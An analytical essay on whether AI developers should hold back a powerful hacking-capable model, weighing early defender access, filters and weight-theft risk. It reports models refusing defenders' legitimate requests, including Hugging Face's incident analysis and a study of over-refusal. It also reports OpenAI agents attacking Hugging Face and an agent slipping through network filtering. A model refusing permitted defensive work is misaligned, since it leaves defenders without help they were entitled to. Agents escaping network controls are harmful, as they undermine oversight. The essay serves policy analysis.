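*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer has finished a new model and chooses how long to let only the defender use it. During that time, the attacker has only the previous model. The attacker and defender race over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

Each side can try one step on one flaw per week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then install the patch at a steady rate until everyone has it after nine weeks, a period based on an industry average of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is out. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can strike every week, and each strike does damage in proportion to the share of users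 who haven't installed the patch.

The chance that a step succeeds in a given week depends on the AI model. There are five of these rates:

| Step | Who takes it | GPT-4o | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | Attacker | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
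| Test the patch | Defender | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a success rate of *κ* takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives a rough idea of who finishes first. Releasing a tested patch always works but uses up a week. For a single flaw, ignoring the attacker's route through the patch, the averages are:

| Who has Mythos Preview (the others have Opus 4.6) | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch is out |
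|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both the attacker and the defender get Mythos Preview, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender gets it, the patch comes out 1.5 weeks before the exploit. If neither gets it, the attacker's lead stays at 1.5 weeks. Withholding a model from everyone therefore keeps defenders from falling further behind but gives them no advantage, and the flaws the model could have found stay in the software.

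Landolt and colleagues solved the full game by working backwards from the last week. When both sides have the same model, the attack frequency (roughly, the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is the damage from one strike on software that nobody has patched. Patches also arrive sooner with the better model, so the average attack presumably does less damage. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rises to −9.47.

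The developer wants the defender to do well but also pays for waiting. Its payoff is

*U* = *u* − *cℓ*

where *u* is the defender's welfare, *c* is the cost of withholding the model for a week, and *ℓ* is the number of weeks the attacker goes without it. With two flaws and a weekly cost of 0.05, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, or 168 days. That improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release and costs the developer 1.2. It also achieves 93% of what the defender would gain if the attacker never got the new model at all. An embargo, which withholds the model from both sides for all 48 weeks, would cost 2.4 and give the defender no head start.

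The researchers varied the five rates at random 150 times for each of four model upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, to see how much the answer depends on them. A window was the best choice in 80–95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. However, these draws were for a single flaw, and the median window for Mythos Preview in them was 12 weeks, not 24.

### How much does the 168-day figure mean?

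Landolt and colleagues estimated the five rates rather than measuring them. They gave GPT-5.1 benchmark results, had it answer as five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and averaged the answers. The variation in the random draws therefore reflects how much one model's answers differed from each other, which is probably less than how far off they could be.

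Some of the game's rates look far too slow. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview takes about three and a half weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, the same model did it in hours.

The rates also explain much of the result about equal access, which the researchers attribute to the attacker's shorter list of steps. With GPT-4o's rates, the patch would come out first on average, after 35 weeks, compared with 39 for the exploit. The attacker takes the lead with later models because, in GPT-5.1's estimates, AI became more than six times better at writing exploits but only about three times better at writing and testing patches. If the real improvement was more even, equal access might not favor attackers. The 48-week limit probably exaggerates the trend too, since an attacker who needs 39 weeks to prepare has little time left to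 strike.

The researchers had no data on the loss from each week of waiting, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the full 48 weeks. A larger loss shortens the window. They also assumed that the developer cares about all of the harm to defenders. A developer that counted only a tenth of that harm would behave as if the weekly loss were ten times as large, or 0.5. Even a permanent advantage for the defender is worth only 3.75, so such a developer wouldn't wait more than about seven weeks.

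The game is also limited to three flaws, because the calculation gets too big with more, while Anthropic's scan of open-source software has produced almost 38,000 findings. Going from one flaw to two doubles the best window in the game, but real defenders can work on many flaws at once, so the window shouldn't be multiplied by thousands for a real backlog. The game doesn't show how long that backlog should take.

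The game's most serious weakness is that it has only one developer and no leaks, so the attacker can't get anything better than the previous model until the window closes. In reality, OpenAI was selling a comparable filtered model within weeks, and the weights of GLM-5.3 were due on day 143, 25 days before a 168-day window would have ended. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for future work.

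The game still supports the more modest conclusion that defenders do better with early access than without it if attackers really are a generation behind. This holds whatever the exact rates. The game also shows that speeding up the testing and writing of patches matters more than slowing the attacker's work on published patches. The success rates for those two defensive steps had the largest influence on how often attacks succeeded.

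### What happened to Glasswing's partners?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some direct evidence on early access. It compares the large US technology companies in Project Glasswing, which had access to Mythos Preview, with Chinese and Russian technology companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

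The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. Mosk therefore provides no evidence that early access reduced the number of attacks, at least so far. But the result weakens the objection that early access would help attackers by producing many more patches for them to draw clues from. The comparison is also imperfect, because Chinese and Russian companies may differ from American ones in other ways that affect what they disclose.

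Some of the benefit may have spread to companies outside the program. Independent researchers paid through bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) reported about half as many flaws in the partners' software and more in other companies' software. They seem to have moved to software that still had flaws to find.

By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is far more than the open-source scan alone, which suggests the partners used their head start. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws they had fixed or how many customers had installed the patches.

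### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey assumes that attackers can find a substitute for the delayed model, some sooner than others. Capable attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, can steal weights, buy resold access or distill a model. Opportunistic attackers have few of those options and use whatever is easy to get. The defenders in Commey's analysis are the many maintainers and organizations without early access, who also have to find a substitute during the delay.

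Suppose that a group finds substitutes at a constant rate *λ*, so that its average wait is 1/*λ* years. Someone who gets a substitute after *T* years keeps it from then on. If *ρ* is the rate at which later benefits count for less, having the substitute forever from that point is worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. Averaging over all possible waiting times gives

*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

where *A* is the group's expected time with the capability, counting later years for less. *A* always increases with *λ*. So capable attackers get more time with the capability than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative case, attackers wait 1.05 years on average, defenders wait 1.43 years, and *ρ* is 0.35. Attackers then have an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months.

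Under the same approach, each group goes without the capability for an average of (1 − e^(−*λτ*))/*λ* during a hold of length *τ*. The table uses a six-month hold. Its waiting times are invented, except for 5.5 months, which is the midpoint of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Average time without the capability during the hold |
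|---|---|---|
| Defenders with early access | None | None |
| Capable attackers | 5.5 months | 3.7 months |
| Defenders without early access | 12 months | 4.7 months |
| Opportunistic attackers | 5 years | 5.7 months |

In this example, the hold delays the excluded defenders a month longer than it delays the capable attackers. It delays opportunistic attackers the most. A state that already has an equally good model isn't delayed at all, so against that state the hold only limits what defenders can do.

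Commey points out that a developer shouldn't necessarily release a model just because doing so would add more to defenders' access than to attackers'. A month with the model could be much more useful to an attacker than to a defender, who still has to turn each finding into a patch and get people to install it. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so releasing it still helps them more.

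It also isn't clear that real defenders are slower than attackers. Defenders can legally buy an ordinary subscription or download an open-weight model. But companies need budgets, approvals and staff, and most can't use stolen weights or a resold account. No one has measured how long either group waits.

### Will protection come first?

A defender-first window only helps if the selected defenders finish their work before capable attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability of this as

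*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, so they take 1/*μ* on average. *λ* is the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the window. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders beat the attackers with no deadline. The second part is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

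Suppose that the window lasts six months and attackers take 5.5 months on average to find a substitute. Defenders who deploy protection in 63 days on average then have about a 71% chance of finishing in time. Those who need a year, perhaps because they run industrial equipment, have only about a 25% chance. Other windows give these results:

| Length of the window | Defenders take 63 days on average | 126 days | One year |
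|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Six months | 71% | 53% | 25% |
| One year | 73% | 57% | 30% |
| No end date | 73% | 57% | 31% |

Extending the window from 63 days to six months helps everyone, but a further extension helps very little because by then the attackers usually have a substitute. Halving the time to deploy protection from 126 days to 63 raises the chance of success much more than doubling a six-month window does. Landolt and colleagues in effect set *λ* to zero, so a longer window looks more useful in their game.

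The 71% figure is too high if the 63-day average covers only installing a finished patch. PHP's maintainers took about ten weeks to repair the PHP2Shell flaws. Adding those ten weeks to the 63 days would bring the total to 133 days and lower the chance of finishing in time to about 51%.

On the other hand, a constant rate *λ* makes attackers look too fast at the start, because somebody has to train the substitute first. If the substitute instead arrived after exactly 5.5 months, the fast defenders would have a 93% chance and the slow ones 37%, so the slow group fares badly on either assumption.

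The 5.5-month figure comes from release dates and test scores, so it is only a proxy for the time attackers need. An attacker with a stolen account could have a substitute much sooner, while one who can't afford the hardware may need much longer.

Developers also have to choose how long to delay before they know when attackers will have a comparable model, and they may guess wrong. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three months later. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, but an attacker needs only one open-weight model.

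### Does restriction beat release?

Commey also compares four policies in a larger calculation that includes harm from misuse, the general benefits of access and the loss of control over published weights. It varies 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations and counts how often each policy gives the best result for society:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
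| Give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Keeping control was best in only 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges but in 32.3% with wider ones, where publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 33.4%. Many of the results were also nearly ties. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but by a negligible margin in 118 of them.

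Much of the case for release in this calculation comes from benefits unrelated to cybersecurity, such as privacy, competition and local control, which the baseline assumes are larger for open weights. As Commey increases these benefits, the share of cases in which keeping control is best falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. These benefits are less relevant to someone deciding only whether a hold prevents attacks.

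The four policies also leave out the option Anthropic chose in June 2026, selling a filtered model to everyone while keeping the weights private. Commey's defender-first policy ends the window by publishing the weights, which no one can undo. Anthropic can still tighten Fable 5's filters or withdraw the model, so ending its hold was less risky than ending the window in the calculation.

The results are more useful for showing how much the decision depends on which kind of attacker does more harm. Keeping control is best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter, but in 38.2% when it is in its highest. Keeping control becomes less attractive as capable attackers find substitutes faster.

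### Who was left off the list?

Some important defenders had no early access in 2026. Two weeks after Glasswing began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency was using it. CISA helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, and operators often look to it when deciding what to fix first. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, so it is unclear how much it could have done with access.

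Several senior technology officials at other US agencies wanted Mythos but were frustrated that the White House hadn't told them how to adopt it, according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and had ordered its agencies to phase out the company's products.

Companies that supply or run industrial control systems were also frustrated at being left out of the first group given access to Mythos, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). They had reason to worry, since hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several US infrastructure sectors. But Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that access alone wouldn't fix anything,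 because a company also has to decide where to start.

No European government had access to Mythos in early May. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that Germany's central bank had urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks couldn't otherwise test themselves against an attacker who had the model.

Part of this delay came from the US government. The White House blocked a plan to add about 70 organizations, citing the risk of misuse and a lack of secure facilities and monitoring for so many users, according to The Next Web. A newspaper report gave a shortage of computing power as the reason, but an Anthropic spokesperson said computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

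Switzerland's financial regulator, by contrast, warned in April that giving banks immediate, broad access could itself be dangerous, because the model might produce more findings than their security teams could handle. That concern is sensible given the backlog among open-source maintainers, and a bank that can't process the findings gains little from early access.

Many of those left out got access in the expansion of June 2, which ComplexDiscovery reported included organizations from France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and several other European countries. But Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered version of the model, to the public only a week later. If the hold was meant to give defenders a head start, this second group got almost none. After the release, its advantage was access to the cyber abilities that Fable 5's filters blocked.

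In the meantime, excluded organizations could still install patches from Microsoft, Cisco and other partners, buy GPT-5.5 from late April, or apply to OpenAI's program. But they couldn't use Mythos Preview on their own code and networks, and no partner was going to check those for them.

### When filters stop the defender

Even a defender with an account can be refused help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

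Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

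According to OpenAI (2026), its agents had been running without the usual filters against cyber misuse. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, still had to deal with those filters while defending itself. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program only after the attack, five months after the program began. A small hospital is even less likely than Hugging Face, a well-known AI company with skilled engineers, to join such a program before it needs one.

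This is a single case, and Hugging Face didn't name the providers that blocked it. Nobody tested how well those commercial models would have done without the filters or how long it would have taken to get an exemption. The case does show that defenders can suddenly need an unfiltered model when there is no time for vetting. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified incident responders an emergency mode, with detailed logging and a review afterwards.

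Older evidence suggests that AI models often refuse defenders' requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. These figures count answers that gave only vague advice as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

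Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. With Fable 5, for instance, a defender gets a weaker model's answer instead of no answer, which is an improvement, though perhaps not a large one during an attack. Vetted access is a better solution than asking users to state their intentions, because anyone can claim to be a defender.

### The attackers a hold does delay

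The best security argument for a hold is that general release would give opportunistic attackers almost the full benefit of the new capability, since they are unlikely to steal weights or build their own model. Commey's finding that control works best when opportunistic misuse is high fits that argument. Opportunistic attackers also tend to choose poorly defended targets, including many of the hospitals, schools and small utilities that patch slowly and rarely get early access. A hold can protect these organizations for a while even if they never use the model.

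No one knows how much harm a delay prevents. Commey lists six quantities that no one has measured, including the damage from attackers who would act only if a model were easy to get. It is unclear whether a million unskilled attackers would do more damage than one state agency.

Filters can provide part of the same benefit without delaying the release. An unskilled attacker is less likely to get around them, while a company that wants help with spreadsheets or ordinary programming can use the model immediately. But filters also hinder defenders like Hugging Face, whose work looks like an attack. A filtered general release with quick vetted access for defenders therefore looks better than withholding the whole model, provided the filters are hard to bypass.

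Opportunistic attackers don't have to wait much longer either once a good open-weight substitute is available. For exploit writing at roughly the level of Mythos Preview, that substitute was probably GLM-5.3, released at the end of August 2026. Anthropic's restrictions on advanced cyber work were still in place in October. By then they did much less to hold back attackers who needed only that level of skill, while defenders without approval still had to go through vetting or use the same Chinese model as the attackers.

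## Does holding a model back raise the risk that it is stolen?

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for an open-weight substitute could try to steal the held model. Holding it back could make theft more tempting, because so few people have the model, and more harmful, because the thief would gain a capability that most defenders lack. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Just Security expected Chinese companies to race harder to keep up, "using distillation attacks or any other means available to them."

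Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. But a closed model's weights sit on company servers whether or not the public can buy access, so general release doesn't remove the reason to steal them. Only publishing the weights would do that, because anyone could then download them.

A thief would have had an advantage over most defenders, at least for a while. In April and May 2026, only about 50 organizations had Mythos Preview. General release in June narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because customers got Fable 5 with its cyber filters and a thief would have got the same model without them. The gap probably narrowed again in late August, when both defenders and attackers could download GLM-5.3.

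A thief may have a better target than the held-back model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a stronger model it had no plans to release. Developers usually have a better model in-house than the ones they sell, so a thief who wants an exclusive capability can find one without waiting for a developer to announce a hold.

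### Stolen weights and borrowed accounts

People use "theft" for two different things. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on private machines, with no filters or logs, and the developer can't get it back, just as with an open-weight model. A secret theft is worse for defenders than an open-weight release because they don't get the model themselves and don't know that attackers have it.

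Someone who uses a hosted model without permission still depends on the developer's servers, where the developer can record the requests and cut off the account. Unauthorized use is much easier than stealing the weights, though, because it may take only a stolen key or a contractor's help. Weights are huge files, and a thief who could secretly transfer only 10 megabits per second would need 13 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes.

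Holding a model back probably makes unauthorized use more likely, since few people would sneak into a service they could buy. The developer can stop that use quickly only if someone is monitoring it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting switched off both the biological weapons filters and the logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that it probably had other, similar problems it didn't know about.

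### How much risk does the wait add?

If the chance of weight theft is *r* per year and stays constant, the chance over *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Suppose *r* is 5%, which is only a guess. The chance of theft over six months is then about 2.5%, whether the developer sells the model during that time or holds it back. The weights also stay on the servers after the hold ends, so a hold doesn't lengthen the period in which somebody could steal them.

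The number of places that store the weights matters more. The table assumes that each site has its own independent 5% risk per year:

| Period | 1 site | 3 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 0.9% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Six months | 2.5% | 7.4% | 23% |
| One year | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Real sites aren't independent. If they share software and administrators, one flaw could open all of them, and extra sites would add less risk than the table shows. But more copies still mean more machines and people to watch. Serving the general public usually takes more computers than serving 50 partners, so general release may raise the chance of theft.

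Holding a model back mainly affects how much damage a theft would do. In an invented example, a theft would cause $50 billion of harm while few defenders have the model, and $30 billion after a filtered general release. If the developer stores the weights at one site in both cases, the expected harm over six months is about $1.3 billion with the hold and $0.8 billion without it. If the developer has to store them at three sites for general release, the expected harm without the hold rises to $2.2 billion, so holding the model is safer. A hold can therefore raise or lower the expected harm from theft, depending on how the developer stores the weights.

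The length of the hold matters too. A longer hold gives a thief more time to steal the model and more time to use it before other people catch up. If a theft is equally likely at any point in a hold of *τ* years, the thief has the model to itself for half the hold on average. When *r* is small, the expected exclusive time is therefore roughly

*rτ*² / 2

If the risk of theft is 5% a year, a thief's expected head start before release is under seven hours for a 63-day hold, 2.3 days for a six-month hold and nine days for a one-year hold. Doubling the hold quadruples the expected head start. These averages are low because most holds would end without a theft. A thief who did succeed during a six-month hold would have a head start of three months on average, or less if an open-weight substitute arrived first.

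*r* depends partly on who wants to steal the model, but this calculation treats it as a property of the developer's security alone. If announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell leads a state to try harder to steal it, *r* rises. On the other hand, general release would give thieves a better hacking tool to use against the developer, even if filters made it less effective. Probably nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which effect is larger.

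### What did people actually get into in 2026?

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on April 23 that a group had got into Mythos Preview almost as soon as Anthropic announced it, had used it continuously since then, and still had access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

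Anthropic's August risk report, as The Next Web describes it, covers what may be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

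This is good evidence that a short list of approved partners doesn't keep everyone else out. The weak point was a vendor that helped Anthropic with its models, so vetting the Glasswing partners more carefully wouldn't have fixed it. The incident also shows an advantage of keeping weights private, because Anthropic could end the access within hours of finding out. But that advantage depends on detecting the access, which Anthropic's own monitoring apparently hadn't done.

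In October, a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing a Washington Post report in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), said Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program. It reached meeting records, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced AI models, but no weights or code for the AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

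An Anthropic spokesperson said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into the company's own software and failed. That is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, but a few days of work by a startup is a much weaker test than months of work by a state. The Slack conversations could also help someone plan a later attack, for example by revealing which employees work on which systems.

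Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic was defending its reputation shortly before its public offering. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that connected outside software is a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

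The OpenAI case involved an insider. On September 30, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed an engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. 凤凰网 reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

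A recorder can't capture model weights, and the criminal complaint includes no explanation of what anyone planned to do with the recordings. Even if the charge is true, the case shows only that someone inside a leading developer was willing to spy on it. An insider with direct access to the weights would be a much bigger problem. The case also doesn't show that holding a model back raises the risk of theft, because OpenAI's secrets are worth recording whether or not it has a model waiting for release.

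None of these incidents involved known theft of a frontier model's weights. A competent state agency that had copied them would try to leave no trace, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Could a developer stop a state?

The usual scale for answering this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the think tank RAND published in 2024. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

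| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
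| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Holding a model back could raise the risk of theft by making the model a higher priority for a state. A developer with level 4 security might stop a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely controlled systems and to give fewer people access. It thought companies would need government help to reach level 5.

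Developers started with weak security. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an early member of Anthropic's security team recalled that in 2022 the team had two members, both part-time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) later set out defenses aimed at non-state attackers, roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3.

Anthropic doesn't claim to have gone much further since. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, says the company hopes to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the attackers that want model weights.

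Protection against those states may require isolated networks, with no outside connection. In May, Anthropic was skeptical that these would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype to see how much the networks would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hadn't focused on the physical security they would need. Its target date for a broad set of other security improvements is July 2027.

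OpenAI's position is harder to judge, but in September an agent reached the public internet through a gap in the company's network filtering. Someone stealing weights would also need a way to get them out of the network. Either company is therefore unlikely to be able to reliably stop a top-priority operation by China or Russia in 2026, whether or not it holds a model back.

### Using the delay to improve security

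A developer can also use a delay to make theft harder. In early April, around the time it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, close to when Fable 5 came out.

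Some of the changes directly address weight theft. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block unapproved outbound traffic. It also used its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them. A developer holding back a strong hacking model is one of the few defenders that can use it.

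Suppose that six months of this security work cuts the yearly risk of theft from 5% to 2%, and that the model stays worth stealing for another year. The total risk over those 18 months falls from 7.4% to 4.5%. This reduction comes from the security work, so a developer would get the same benefit if it could do the same work while selling the model, and no benefit if it held the model back without improving security.

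Holding a model back lowers the risk of theft only if the delay lets engineers work on security instead of a product launch, or if it reduces access to the model. A model with few users is easier to isolate than one that serves millions of customers, and limiting use by employees and agents during the delay reduces access further.

Both measures still leave a finished model on the servers. Delaying training avoids that, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Anthropic delayed training by six weeks partly to give itself time to improve its security first.

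## Does it help if one developer waits alone?

Anthropic chose that training delay though no rival had promised to do the same. It has also put three other limits on itself, and Amodei described all four in his essay of November 30, 2026.

| What Anthropic limited | For how long | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
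| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Keeping customers from misusing the models |
| Internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | Keeping the model from taking unauthorized actions |
| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | Slowing the loop in which AI builds better AI |

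The pause on general release has no end date. Anthropic had found that its filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require," according to a passage Johnson quotes. The training delay has an end date, but Amodei wrote that it could run past January if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress.

The training delay may not have been a real sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. This is hard to rule out because outsiders can't see when a training run was supposed to start.

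The staff changes make it less likely. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, access similar to an employee's, so they could in principle check whether the delay changed the company's plans.

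### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for acting alone is that other companies will copy what works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and said Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

In the November essay, Amodei described one way a company's responsible practices can influence other companies. Many people join Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media.

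A company that waits also shows that waiting is feasible, which makes it harder for rivals to tell a regulator otherwise. By explaining why it waited, it gives governments information about risks that only developers can see. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any law required them, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. This sequence is consistent with one company's example influencing policy, although the White House may have had other reasons.

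The November delay is weaker evidence that any developer could afford to wait. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had investors' money. OpenAI still has to raise money, so it would be taking a bigger risk by waiting.

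Karpf objects more broadly that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest can't be aligned, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators can report a problem but can't penalize the company for it.

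Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, and that its progress there pushes others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He argues that a company can pull others upward more strongly when it leads, but concedes that it can still do so to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz therefore sees little reason to accept the extra speed, especially because he considers Anthropic's own safety standard far too low.

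He also doubts the recruiting argument a little. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think the company likes, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. This seems a minor problem if the practice is a good one. A bigger problem for cyber hardening is that people who choose an employer for its safety record may not care much how long it delays a model so that water utilities can install patches.

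### Does a cautious developer lose its influence?

If a careful developer falls behind, somebody less careful may build the most powerful systems first. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with rough, hypothetical numbers. In the example, Anthropic believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only a 60% chance if a rival does, so stopping alone would be a bad choice.

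A short delay is a much better one. Suppose that Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first, so the overall chance that things go well is 70%. A delay cuts its chance of being first to 45%, but the extra work raises its own chance of success from 80% to 80% + *g*. The delay is worthwhile if

0.45 × (80% + *g*) + 0.55 × 60% > 70%

which requires *g* to be more than about 2.2 percentage points. The 50% and 45% are invented, and the example concerns AI that escapes human control, not criminals who use it for hacking. But it shows that a developer can reject stopping and still sensibly accept six weeks.

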